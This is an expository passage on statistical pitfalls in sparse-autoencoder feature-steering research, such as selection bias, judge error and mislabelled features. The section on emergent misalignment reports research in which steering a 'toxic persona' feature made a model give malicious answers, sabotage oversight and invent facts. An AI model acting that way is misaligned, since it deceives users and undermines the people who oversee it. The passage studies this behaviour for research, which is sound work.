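Researchers can leave the held-out set untouched until the end and still bias the result by choosing how to analyse it, such as which scorer to use and whether to drop incoherent answers. Four such decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses. If the errors of these analyses have a correlation of 0.8, picking the highest-scoring one adds about 0.7 points to a useless feature's score on 1,300 questions.

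Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much defensible choices can change a conclusion in interpretability research. The study looked for the "circuit", or set of internal connections, that produces GPT-2 small's behaviour on a name-completion task. Mahale varied seven choices, including the scoring metric and the way of disabling connections, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

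Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of analyses, located the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common, from 28%, located it in the late layers. Using the same metric throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Much of the rest came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits disagreed 38% of the time in the same comparison, so the analyses contained some information.

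The study covers one small model and one task, and its results may not apply to steering, where the outcome is a measured change in accuracy. But it shows that a reader can learn little from a single analysis without knowing which others the researchers tried.

*Preregistration* means recording the analysis plan publicly before collecting the results. Mahale preregistered a timestamped version of the code and drafted two abstracts beforehand, one for each possible outcome. Mahale listed every later deviation in a separate file, in which earlier entries could not be changed, and recorded whether each decision came before or after seeing the result it affected. One of the seven search methods crashed on every run, and Mahale reported this instead of repairing or replacing the method without disclosing it.

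For the final test of a feature screen, a preregistration would need to fix:

- the features, with the layer, strength and token positions for each
- the held-out questions and the number of answers to each
- the scorer, and what happens to incoherent answers
- the main result, the statistical test and its threshold
- when the researchers will look at the data, and when they will stop.

A preregistered analysis can still be misleading. Mahale had planned to test whether the statements disagreed by at least 0.10 more than the circuits' actual behaviour did. The margin was 0.33, so the prediction succeeded. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the margin fell below 0.10 at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those it was negative. The paper reports both results and identifies which one Mahale had planned.

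## How published screens chose and tested their features

### Ten features out of 2.1 million

Further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a language model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the features behind it in OpenAI's model GPT-4o. They measured misalignment on 44 prompts, for example a request for ways to make money quickly. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The screen had four stages:

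1. Rank all 2.1 million SAE features from the model's middle layer by how much their activation on the 44 prompts rose after the bad training, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
2. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000 at a strength of 0.4, relative to the typical size of the activations, and keep the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. Steer with those 40 at 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and give each feature the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
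4. Keep the ten features with the strongest effect.

With one answer per prompt, stages 2 and 3 take about 70,000 steered answers, while testing every feature in the dictionary at 15 strengths would take 1.4 billion.

The screen used the same 44 prompts to rank the features, select the final ten and calculate their reported scores. The ranking should add little selection bias because it uses activations, not graded answers, though it may still favour features that matter more on these prompts than on others. Stages 2 and 4 select by score, so the scores of the ten features are probably somewhat too high.

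Two things limit this bias. First, the researchers chose each steering strength by coherence, which avoids taking a second maximum over misalignment scores. Second, an aligned model almost never gives a malicious answer, and steering with a useless feature rarely changes that, so even the highest misalignment score among 1,000 useless features should be close to zero. False positives are therefore much less likely than in the imaginary screen.

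A screen can still overestimate the effects of features that do work. If a feature's misalignment rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, its average over 44 prompts has a standard error of 4.5 points, and sampling more answers per prompt does not reduce that error.

Wang and colleagues also ran several checks on other models or other data. When they steered misaligned models against the ten features, misalignment fell. This is useful evidence, but they list such suppression among the criteria for a relevant feature, so it may have influenced which features they chose. They also report no comparison with random directions, and steering equally strongly in an unrelated direction might have reduced misalignment too.

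They then repeated the ranking with examples from the training datasets instead of the 44 prompts. Eight of the ten features stayed in the top 1,000, and the four strongest ranked between 45th and 73rd. The first stage could therefore find the most important features without the evaluation prompts, although the steering stages still used those prompts.

The evidence is best for the strongest feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona" because it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the model better at predicting the text of every incorrect-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost every correct-advice one. This test used neither the 44 prompts nor the grader. In another experiment, steering with the same feature made the model more likely to sabotage oversight and to invent facts, but not to pretend it had used tools it lacked.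 On a wider set of 179 prompts, at least 135 of them new, the feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors. Selection is very unlikely to explain all these results. The evidence for the other nine features, and for their order, is weaker.

### The same method on open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained a misaligned and an aligned version of each model on medical, legal and security questions, and ranked features by the difference in activation between the two versions on the 44 prompts. This comparison should cancel out features that respond only to the subject matter. They then read the descriptions of the top 200 features in each subject, looking for themes such as deception and sarcasm, and picked 25 to 39 features per model.

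Vetter and colleagues scored each feature at each strength on eight questions, with 30 answers per question. They kept OpenAI's 10% limit on incoherent answers. OpenAI's researchers used the highest strength within that limit, but Vetter and colleagues used the one that produced the most misalignment, and they tried extra strengths for promising features. Their rule picks the highest misalignment score across strengths as well as across features, a second selection step that OpenAI's rule avoids.

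| Model | Features steered | Features that induced misalignment | Misalignment with best feature | Highest misalignment after bad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last column uses the results for individual subjects. The paper's summary gives lower figures, 22.9% for Llama and 24.6% for Qwen. Using the lower Llama figure would make Llama's best feature look stronger than the bad training.

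A comparison with random features shows that such a screen contains little noise. For each model, the researchers steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same top-200 lists, tried several strengths and kept the best coherent result. These results averaged 0.06% misalignment in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. On 240 answers, 0.06% is one misaligned answer for every seven features, so a feature with no effect is very unlikely to score 25% by chance. The hand-picked features averaged 4.6%, 2.2% and 3.3%, and the overall difference was 3.3 points (permutation test, p < 0.001). The comparison is fair because the random features also had a search over strengths, although the promising features had a few extra tries.

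The exact percentages are less certain, because the 240 answers come from only eight questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 240 answers carry as much information as about 25 independent ones, so a rate of 35% has a standard error of more than 9 points. The 7.5-point lead that Gemma 2's best feature has over the bad training could easily be noise.

With steering in the opposite direction, one Gemma 2 feature reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three subjects, but the features that induced the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not suppress it consistently. The random features were used only to test whether steering induces misalignment, so they provide no comparison for suppression. Earlier work by Arditi and Chen provides other evidence. It used the same SAEs but chose features differently, and its list included three of the four effective Llama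 features and one of the Qwen features.

Neither study supports relying on activation rank alone. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a feature's rank and its steering effect. OpenAI's ten features originally ranked between 10th and 573rd, and a candidate list of the top 100 would have missed six of them.

### Pruning with very few validation questions

*CorrSteer* screens features by correlation instead of steering. From about 16,000 features in each of 25 layers of Gemma-2 2B, or 32,000 in each of 31 layers of LLaMA-3.1 8B, it picks the one in each layer whose activity correlates most strongly with correct answers. A formula sets each feature's steering strength, so there is no search over strengths. One version steers with all the picked features together. A pruned version first tests each picked feature alone on validation questions and keeps only those that raise accuracy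 above the unsteered model's.

The table gives results for Gemma-2 2B on four of the eight benchmarks, as averages and standard deviations over five random seeds (three for GSM8K). BBQ measures social bias, HarmBench measures refusal of harmful requests, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

| Benchmark | No steering | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2 ± 0.04 | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 54.7 ± 1.2 |
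| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 59.5 ± 0.2 | 62.1 ± 0.8 | 66.0 ± 2.2 |
| HarmBench | 46.6 ± 2.8 | 73.8 ± 8.8 | 66.1 ± 20.2 |
| GSM8K | 54.4 ± 0.4 | 40.3 ± 24.4 | 53.1 ± 0.7 |

On MMLU, the pruned version scored 0.8 points lower than the unpruned one and varied twice as much between seeds. If the two versions' errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is 0.6 points, so the results don't show that pruning lowers the score. Pruning clearly helped on ambiguous BBQ questions. It also prevented a collapse on GSM8K, although no version beat the unsteered model there.

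The appendix describes separate data for selecting, pruning and testing. Feature selection used 4,000 questions when a benchmark had enough. MMLU and BBQ have fixed test sets, so different seeds changed only the selection data. GSM8K had 1,000 questions for selection and 50 for validation. HarmBench and SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, had 27% for selection, 3% for validation and 70% for testing, which for HarmBench meant 108, 12 and 280 prompts. The appendix doesn't give the size of the validation set for MMLU.

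Twelve prompts are far too few to decide which features to keep. At the imaginary screen's flip rate of 10%, a useless feature would pass the pruning test about 30% of the time, and a feature that truly adds 5 points would pass only about half the time. This noise probably contributes to the pruned version's 20-point spread on HarmBench. It doesn't inflate the score, which comes from the 280 separate test prompts.

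The LLaMA results favour pruning slightly more. The pruned version did better on five of seven benchmarks, tied on SimpleQA and did worse on HarmBench. But the paper doesn't report how much these scores varied between seeds, and some differences are tiny. On MMLU, accuracy was 61.41% without steering, 61.71% with the unpruned version and 61.73% with the pruned one. The unpruned version corrected 299 wrong answers and turned 264 right ones wrong. That net gain of 35 answers is only about 1.5 times its standard error (√563 ≈ 24). In Gemma-2 2B, the unpruned version corrected 697 MMLU answers on average and turned 182 right ones wrong, a difference far too large to be chance.

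The LLaMA figures for HarmBench are also inconsistent. The unsteered model scored 0.71%, or two correct refusals in 280, so at most two correct answers could have turned wrong in the pruned version, but the table of changed answers lists seven.

Much of Gemma's gain on MMLU may come from answering in the right format. The unsteered model sometimes produced something other than A, B, C or D, and its accuracy rose to 55.39% when the researchers restricted it to those four letters. Steering with the unpruned version averaged 55.48% over five seeds, practically the same as the restricted model without steering. The researchers argue that steering does more than correct the format, citing the 56.32% that the unpruned version reached with one seed. Steering still gave 55.12% after they removed the features with formatting-related descriptions, but features with other descriptions can also affect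 format.

### Controls that broke the model

The paper compares its MMLU result with two controls, one using features selected with shuffled correctness labels and the other using the same number of random features per layer. Accuracy fell to 6.24% with shuffled labels and 6.29% with random features. When the researchers restricted answers to the four letters, both controls scored about 29%, little better than guessing.

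These scores are far below those of the unsteered model, so they are easy to beat. A control that stops the model answering normally can show that arbitrary steering does damage, but not that the real features' meanings caused the improvement. The method's formula implies that a randomly chosen feature should usually have little effect, since most SAE features are rarely active and their average activation is close to zero. The collapse suggests that the random features were steered more strongly than this formula would normally prescribe. Matching the controls for disruption, as Luo and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

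The shuffled-label control is also hard to interpret. The published rule keeps the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer. With 4,000 questions and no real association, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.016, and the highest of even 100 such correlations would average 0.04. The rule should therefore select a feature in nearly every layer even when the labels are shuffled. The paper reports a correlation of 0.038 in one layer and no features "above threshold" in the rest, but the published rule has no threshold other than zero. The control seems to have used a stricter selection rule than the published one, so it doesn't show how well features selected by chance would perform.

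Selecting SAE features by correlation gave 55.5% on MMLU, but other steering methods came close. Selecting features by mutual information, another measure of association, gave 55.0%, and an ordinary steering vector built without an SAE gave 55.1%. Given the spread between seeds, neither is clearly worse. The gain on MMLU is real for Gemma-2 2B, but the evidence doesn't show that it depends on choosing features by correlation.

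### The best of 32 random subsets

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, question top-k selection. Their method, NIFS, adds features whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. It is meant to recover concepts that an SAE has split into several features, some of which rank low. The main experiments used one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, with SAEs of about 65,000 and 131,000 features, and steered with the sum of many features. The three tasks were following the supplied text when it conflicts with the model's knowledge, writing more positive film reviews, and avoiding toxic language.

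To test top-k selection, researchers compared the 100 top-ranked features with 32 partly random sets. Each set kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these sets steered the model better than the top 100, which the researchers took as direct evidence that top-k selection can miss better combinations.

But if the scores of the 32 random sets follow a bell curve, the highest is expected to lie 2.07 standard deviations above their average. If the top-100 set were no better or worse than a typical random set, it would have only a 1 in 33 chance of scoring highest, so at least one of the 32 random sets would beat it 97% of the time.

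At least one random set would probably beat the top-100 set even if top-k selection were better. If the random sets' scores differed only by noise and the top-100 set were truly one standard deviation better, this would still happen about 83% of the time. Some random sets may really be better, but finding out would require retesting the winners on new prompts.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that random replacements usually hurt performance. On the toxicity task with Gemma-2-2B, the researchers combined the core features chosen by NIFS with random features from its candidate pool. This did worse than ordinary top-k selection for all four ranking methods, by 0.8 to 5.1 points. Adding similar features instead of random ones did better than top-k selection in all four cases, by 1.0 to 1.7 points.

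This comparison and the main results both support NIFS better than the 32 random sets do. In the main results, NIFS improved the average score in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, by an average of 1.4 points over five seeds. Seventeen of these improvements were significant at p < 0.1, whereas chance alone would produce two or three significant differences, counting both directions. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because they share models and questions, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck.

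The tuning makes the size of the improvement less certain. Liu and colleagues chose the number of features, k, for both ordinary selection and NIFS by testing 15 values from 100 to 1,500, so this choice need not favour NIFS. They also chose how many similar features to add for each task, which ordinary selection doesn't involve. They report in the appendix that they based that choice on validation performance, but they don't describe the validation questions. If these were also the test questions, picking the best of ten equally good settings could have added up to about 0.8 points, given the usual spread between seeds. The average improvement is larger than that, but many of the individual improvements are not.

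The ablation results, which test NIFS without one of its parts, also contain a labelling error. The baseline scores listed for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B are identical to those listed elsewhere for knowledge conflicts in Llama-2-7B.

### Small test sets and tuning on reported results

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compares steering with one SAE feature to steering with the average difference in activations between two kinds of prompt. Xie found the features most active on prompts with an instruction or worked examples, then removed those that were also among the most active without them. This usually left two to five candidates per task. Xie ran the experiments once, on Gemma-2 models.

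For most instruction tasks, Xie used 50% of the examples to find features, 30% for validation and 20% for testing. The test sets had 82 examples for JSON formatting, 87 for uppercase and 90 for lowercase, which is consistent with the published percentages. On the lowercase task, the two candidate features succeeded on 83 and 82 of the 90 examples and the average-difference vector succeeded on 86, so the gaps are too small to rank the methods. On the uppercase task, the best feature succeeded on 71 of 87 examples and the average-difference vector on 57, which is better evidence of a real difference.

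The tests of ten response languages were smaller still. Xie had fewer than 30 examples per language and reserved half of them for testing. With 15 test examples, one answer changes the score by nearly 7 points. Xie did not repeat the runs, but this matters less than the small number of questions, because Xie made the model's word choice almost deterministic and a second run would give nearly the same answers.

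The mathematics results have a different problem. Constant steering made the model repeat words, so Xie let the strength fade as the answer grew:

strength at token t = starting strength/(1 + 0.5t)^k

Here k sets how fast the steering fades. In the tuning experiments with Gemma-2-9B, the highest accuracy was 52.16% on GSM8K, with k = 3, and 70.80% on SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems, with k = 4. The main results table reports the same two scores, so the results used to choose k are also the reported results. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, by contrast, the settings were frozen before testing.

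The SVAMP score also doesn't fit the stated split. A 20% test set would contain 200 of the 1,000 problems, so every score would be a multiple of 0.5%. A score of 70.8% is 708 out of 1,000, which means Xie scored the full set. For GSM8K, Xie did clearly separate the data, reserving 500 training problems for finding features and using all 1,319 official test problems for scoring them.

The choice of k matters more in some comparisons than in others. Xie reports results for four values of k. If all four were equally good, the highest score would be about one standard error above its true value, or at most 1.5 points on either benchmark. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B scored 22.37% on GSM8K and 64.70% on SVAMP. The gains from steering, 30 and 6 points, are much too large to come from picking the best k.

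The feature's advantage over a simple prompt is much less certain. Appending the word "to", which required no choice of k, gave 51.55% on GSM8K and 68.30% on SVAMP, only 0.6 and 2.5 points below the feature. The average-difference vector did better than the feature on GSM8K, at 58.68%, but worse on SVAMP. Xie observes that steering with the feature works much like adding a guiding word to the prompt.

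## What a held-out gain does not show

Suppose a frozen feature adds 3 points on 1,300 held-out questions, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers may then want to say that the feature carries out the task, for example that it does the arithmetic. That conclusion needs four further assumptions, and separating dev questions from held-out ones tests none of them:

- The scorer is as accurate on steered answers as on unsteered ones.
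- Steering acts on the content of the answer, not on its letter, position or format.
- The feature represents the computation itself, not words that tend to accompany it.
- The effect extends beyond one layer, one strength and one kind of prompt.

### Errors in the scorer

Many steering experiments use a language model as a judge. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge then reports an accuracy of

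q₁·θ + (1 − q₀)·(1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If these rates are the same with and without steering, the average measured gain is the true gain multiplied by the difference between the rates, 0.6. A true gain of 3 points therefore averages 1.8 when measured, and a feature with no effect still averages zero.

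A held-out gain can be false if steering changes the judge's error rates. Suppose a feature makes answers sound more confident, so that the judge accepts 36% of the wrong ones instead of 30%, while true accuracy stays at 50%. Measured accuracy then rises from 60% to 63%. This false gain appears on both the dev set and the held-out set, and adding questions makes it more statistically significant. A change in error rates can also hide a real gain. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge is 3 points less likely to recognise correct answers from the changed system, which turns a true gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points.

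A search over many features makes false gains more likely, because it favours features whose answers the judge overrates. In the imaginary screen with τ = 1, suppose the judge's errors also raise or lower each feature's score, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner then scores about +8.0 on the dev set and +2.3 on the held-out set, and half of the held-out gain is judge error.

Researchers can correct for the judge's errors if people label a sample of answers to estimate q₁ and q₀. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of estimates for two systems that the judge scores with different accuracy. In the example above, applying the unsteered error rates to the steered answers would raise the false gain from 3 points to 5. Labelling both steered and unsteered answers solves this but takes a lot of work, because an 80% chance of detecting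 the difference between 30% and 36% requires about 960 wrong answers of each kind. It is quicker to read only the answers whose verdict flipped, which would be about 130 pairs at a flip rate of 10%. This would reveal wrong answers that the judge accepted only after steering, but not real changes that the judge missed.

*MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering studies typically rely on a single judge model, and that nobody has established how reliable such judges are for this purpose. The judge's instructions also affect its scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues revised their judge's instructions, but warn that a judge may still find a concept in a text that contains only loosely related words. Error rates can also change with steering strength, as they probably did for the keyword scorer in Khan and colleagues' refusal experiments.

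An answer key removes the need for a judge, but a program still has to extract the answer from the model's output. Better formatting can therefore be mistaken for better accuracy, as may have happened in CorrSteer's MMLU result.

### When a model supplies the outcomes

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study a more severe version of the problem. They consider decisions such as which city to send each refugee to, where nobody can observe how the same person would have fared elsewhere. Analysts fit a model to past outcomes, use it to choose the assignments, and then use a model again to estimate the benefit. If R is the evaluating model's error for a given person and city,

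expected estimate = true result + average R over the chosen assignments

Using separate data keeps the selection from favouring features that merely benefit from random errors in the evaluating model. It doesn't help if the selecting and evaluating models are wrong about the same cases.

One of their examples resembles a search over steering strengths. Suppose an outcome rises steadily from 0 to 10 as a dose goes from 0 to 0.9, then drops back to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with data on every dose fits a straight line through zero and gets a slope of 9.5. Based on that line, the analyst would choose a dose of 1 and expect an outcome of 9.5, but the true outcome is 0. A second analyst with entirely new data would fit the same line and confirm the result.

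Bastani and colleagues also simulated a refugee placement problem in which no assignment could raise overall employment. Using a method copied from an influential study, they still estimated gains of around 60%. The same model chose and evaluated the assignments, so this figure doesn't show what happens when those steps use separate data. Retraining the evaluating model on resampled data removed most of the bias for one type of model and none for another. The evidence that bias can remain after a full data split comes from the mathematical examples.

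Steering experiments mostly avoid this problem because researchers generate the steered answers instead of predicting them. Bastani and colleagues say that ordinary averages are unbiased when everyone gets the same treatment from a finite list. A feature screen that steers every question the same way fits this description, so their result gives no reason to doubt a held-out gain scored with a reliable answer key. If a judge scores the answers instead, R is the judge's error on steered answers, and the formula applies. It would also apply if researchers used a model to pick a different feature for each question and to predict the resulting accuracy.

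### Steering towards a letter

Steering can produce a correctly scored change in an unintended way. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors carry the meaning of an answer or just its option letter. They used NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour is taboo, normal or expected depending on context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

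The researchers built vectors in the usual way from contrasting pairs, such as an expected case and a taboo one. In these prompts, A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and changed only what the letters meant in the held-out questions. If A now means "expected", the vector for "expected" should favour A if it encodes the meaning, but still favour C if it encodes the letter.

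The table shows the average shift that steering caused in four models' preference between two answers, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. The units are differences in log-probability, so a shift of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
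| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The original test can't separate the two explanations. In the second and third rows, where no letter kept its meaning, steering moved the models slightly away from the intended answer.

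Further tests traced the effect to the letters. When Gao and colleagues built the vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, the letter effect fell by 98%. They also isolated the part of each vector that most directly changes the letters' probabilities. This part made up 15% of the vector's squared length but produced 96% of the letter effect.

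The results varied between models and tasks. In a larger test that also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, the Qwen model followed the meaning more than the identifier, while the other three did the opposite. On the Social Chemistry 101 dataset, the shift towards the meaning was larger under all five relabellings. But that experiment steered three of the four models at earlier layers, and vectors from the middle of the network also favoured the meaning on NormBank. The layer may therefore explain the difference as well as the task does.

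These vectors were built from labelled examples, and the outcome was a shift in preference, not accuracy. In an accuracy screen, a push towards one letter brings no gain if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, but it can if the key is uneven. Suppose a model guesses evenly among four options on half the questions, and C is correct on 31% of those. A feature that turns every guess into C adds 3 percentage points to accuracy, and the gain will replicate on held-out questions with the same uneven key. Shuffling the answer options in the held-out set would reveal that the gain depends on the key.

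Gao and colleagues also retested three published vectors on two Llama 2 models, comparing multiple-choice results with free-form answers scored from 0 to 10. The hallucination vector worked in both formats. The refusal vector had a large multiple-choice effect but no clear effect on free-form answers. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but raised the free-form score by 1.1. Their judges agreed closely with people on 180 of the answers, so judge error is unlikely to explain these differences. An effect found by screening features on multiple-choice questions may therefore not carry over to ordinary conversation.

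### Features named after reasoning

A feature's name can also overstate what the feature represents. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing activity on worked solutions with activity on ordinary text, but these texts also differ in vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text in each of many combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then took text without reasoning and inserted a few words that strongly activate each feature.

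Ma and colleagues tried eight ways of inserting words and used the strongest result for each feature. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each group became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations. With 500 texts per condition, choosing the strongest of eight results adds only about 0.09 standard deviations on average, so selection bias doesn't explain the result.

Another language model wrote counterexamples to test 248 of the remaining features. One feature was as active on "First, I need to wipe the table" as on a plan for a calculation. It stayed inactive when the model reworded the calculation without that opening. None of the 248 met the paper's definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

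That definition is strict, because a feature that responds to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning would fail it. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features. The study gives good reason to distrust the label "reasoning feature", but it doesn't show that SAEs capture nothing about reasoning.

They also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the features, each at only one strength, twice its highest activation on reasoning text. The table gives the number of correct answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

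| Feature steered | AIME (30 questions) | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 (26.7%) | 75 (37.9%) |
| 1053 | 6 (20.0%) | 27 (13.6%) |
| 0 | 3 (10.0%) | 40 (20.2%) |
| 578 | 8 (26.7%) | 66 (33.3%) |

One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so feature 1053's loss of 6.7 points is a net change of two answers and could easily be chance. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but with the same feature steered, the model gave 48 fewer correct answers on GPQA. Its score there is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The steering strength may have been too high, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether gentler steering would help.

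Ma and colleagues would not have treated a gain as evidence of reasoning either. Suppose a feature detects the word "wait". Steering with it makes the model write "wait" more often, which may lead the model to check its work and correct a mistake. Accuracy rises, but the model could already check its work, and the feature only triggered the checking.

Experiments with other steering vectors support this argument. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a vector trained to improve reasoning and added at the last layer mainly raised the probability of one opening word, "To" in Qwen models and "Step" in Llama. Adding "To" to the prompt without steering reproduced a substantial part of the gain. Xie similarly found that on school mathematics, the word "to" did nearly as well as the best SAE feature.

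*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets similar evidence more favourably. Steering Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems made "Let" the most likely first word, and the paper concludes that a single feature can trigger reasoning. That feature had little effect when applied at any step after the first, while the effect of ten features together faded more gradually. "Trigger" is a fair description of the single feature, since a feature that carried out the reasoning should still matter later in the solution. Researchers should compare steering with supplying the first word before claiming more.

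### Other layers, strengths and prompts

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's feature-steering demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 33,000 features for each of its 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. For example, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita without steering, and with coffee when they steered with a coffee feature at strength 2.

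Small changes in the settings could undo such results. A feature labelled as about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 and tea at 6, and at 8 the model's grammar began to fail. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis only at 2. Other features had no visible effect below 10. Steering worked best in the middle layers, while steering early layers tended to produce chaotic text and steering late layers tended to have little effect.

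Labels did not predict these differences. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently. The one in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff", and steering against it made the model avoid the word "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. Another feature, labeled as being about wine and coffee, was active after "cup of" even when the next word was "poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone.

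Ronge and colleagues present these as examples and do not measure how often steering fails. They also sampled the model's words at random with one fixed seed. Any small disturbance can change which word is sampled, so the switch to soccer may have nothing to do with the tennis feature. Still, a held-out gain at strength 5 is no evidence about strength 6, and Raj's frozen vectors often had much less effect when applied to a different subject.

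### When a reliable gain may be enough

Someone who only wants more correct answers may not care how steering produces them. Ronge and colleagues defend this view by comparing steering to medicine, where regulators approve drugs without knowing every pathway they act through, as long as trials show what the drugs do. On this view, researchers should ask how a feature affects the output, and how reliably they can predict those effects, before asking what the feature represents. Ma and colleagues likewise accept that a feature can be useful for steering even if its name is wrong.

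A held-out gain counts, however the feature produces it, if it is measured against an answer key on questions like those the model will face in use. A feature that works by making the model begin its answer with "To" still produces more correct answers, although adding the word to the prompt would be simpler. But a feature that makes the model favour the letter C stops helping once the answer key changes. Knowing how steering produces a gain helps predict where the gain will disappear.

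Drug trials also cover different groups of patients and record side effects. A held-out set drawn from the same source as the dev set is more like a trial at one hospital. To test one frozen feature more broadly, researchers could try the chosen strength and one on either side of it, under four orderings of the answer options, on the same 1,300 questions. With an unsteered run for each ordering, that takes 20,800 answers, only about 2% of what the imaginary screen used. They should report all twelve gains, not just the best.
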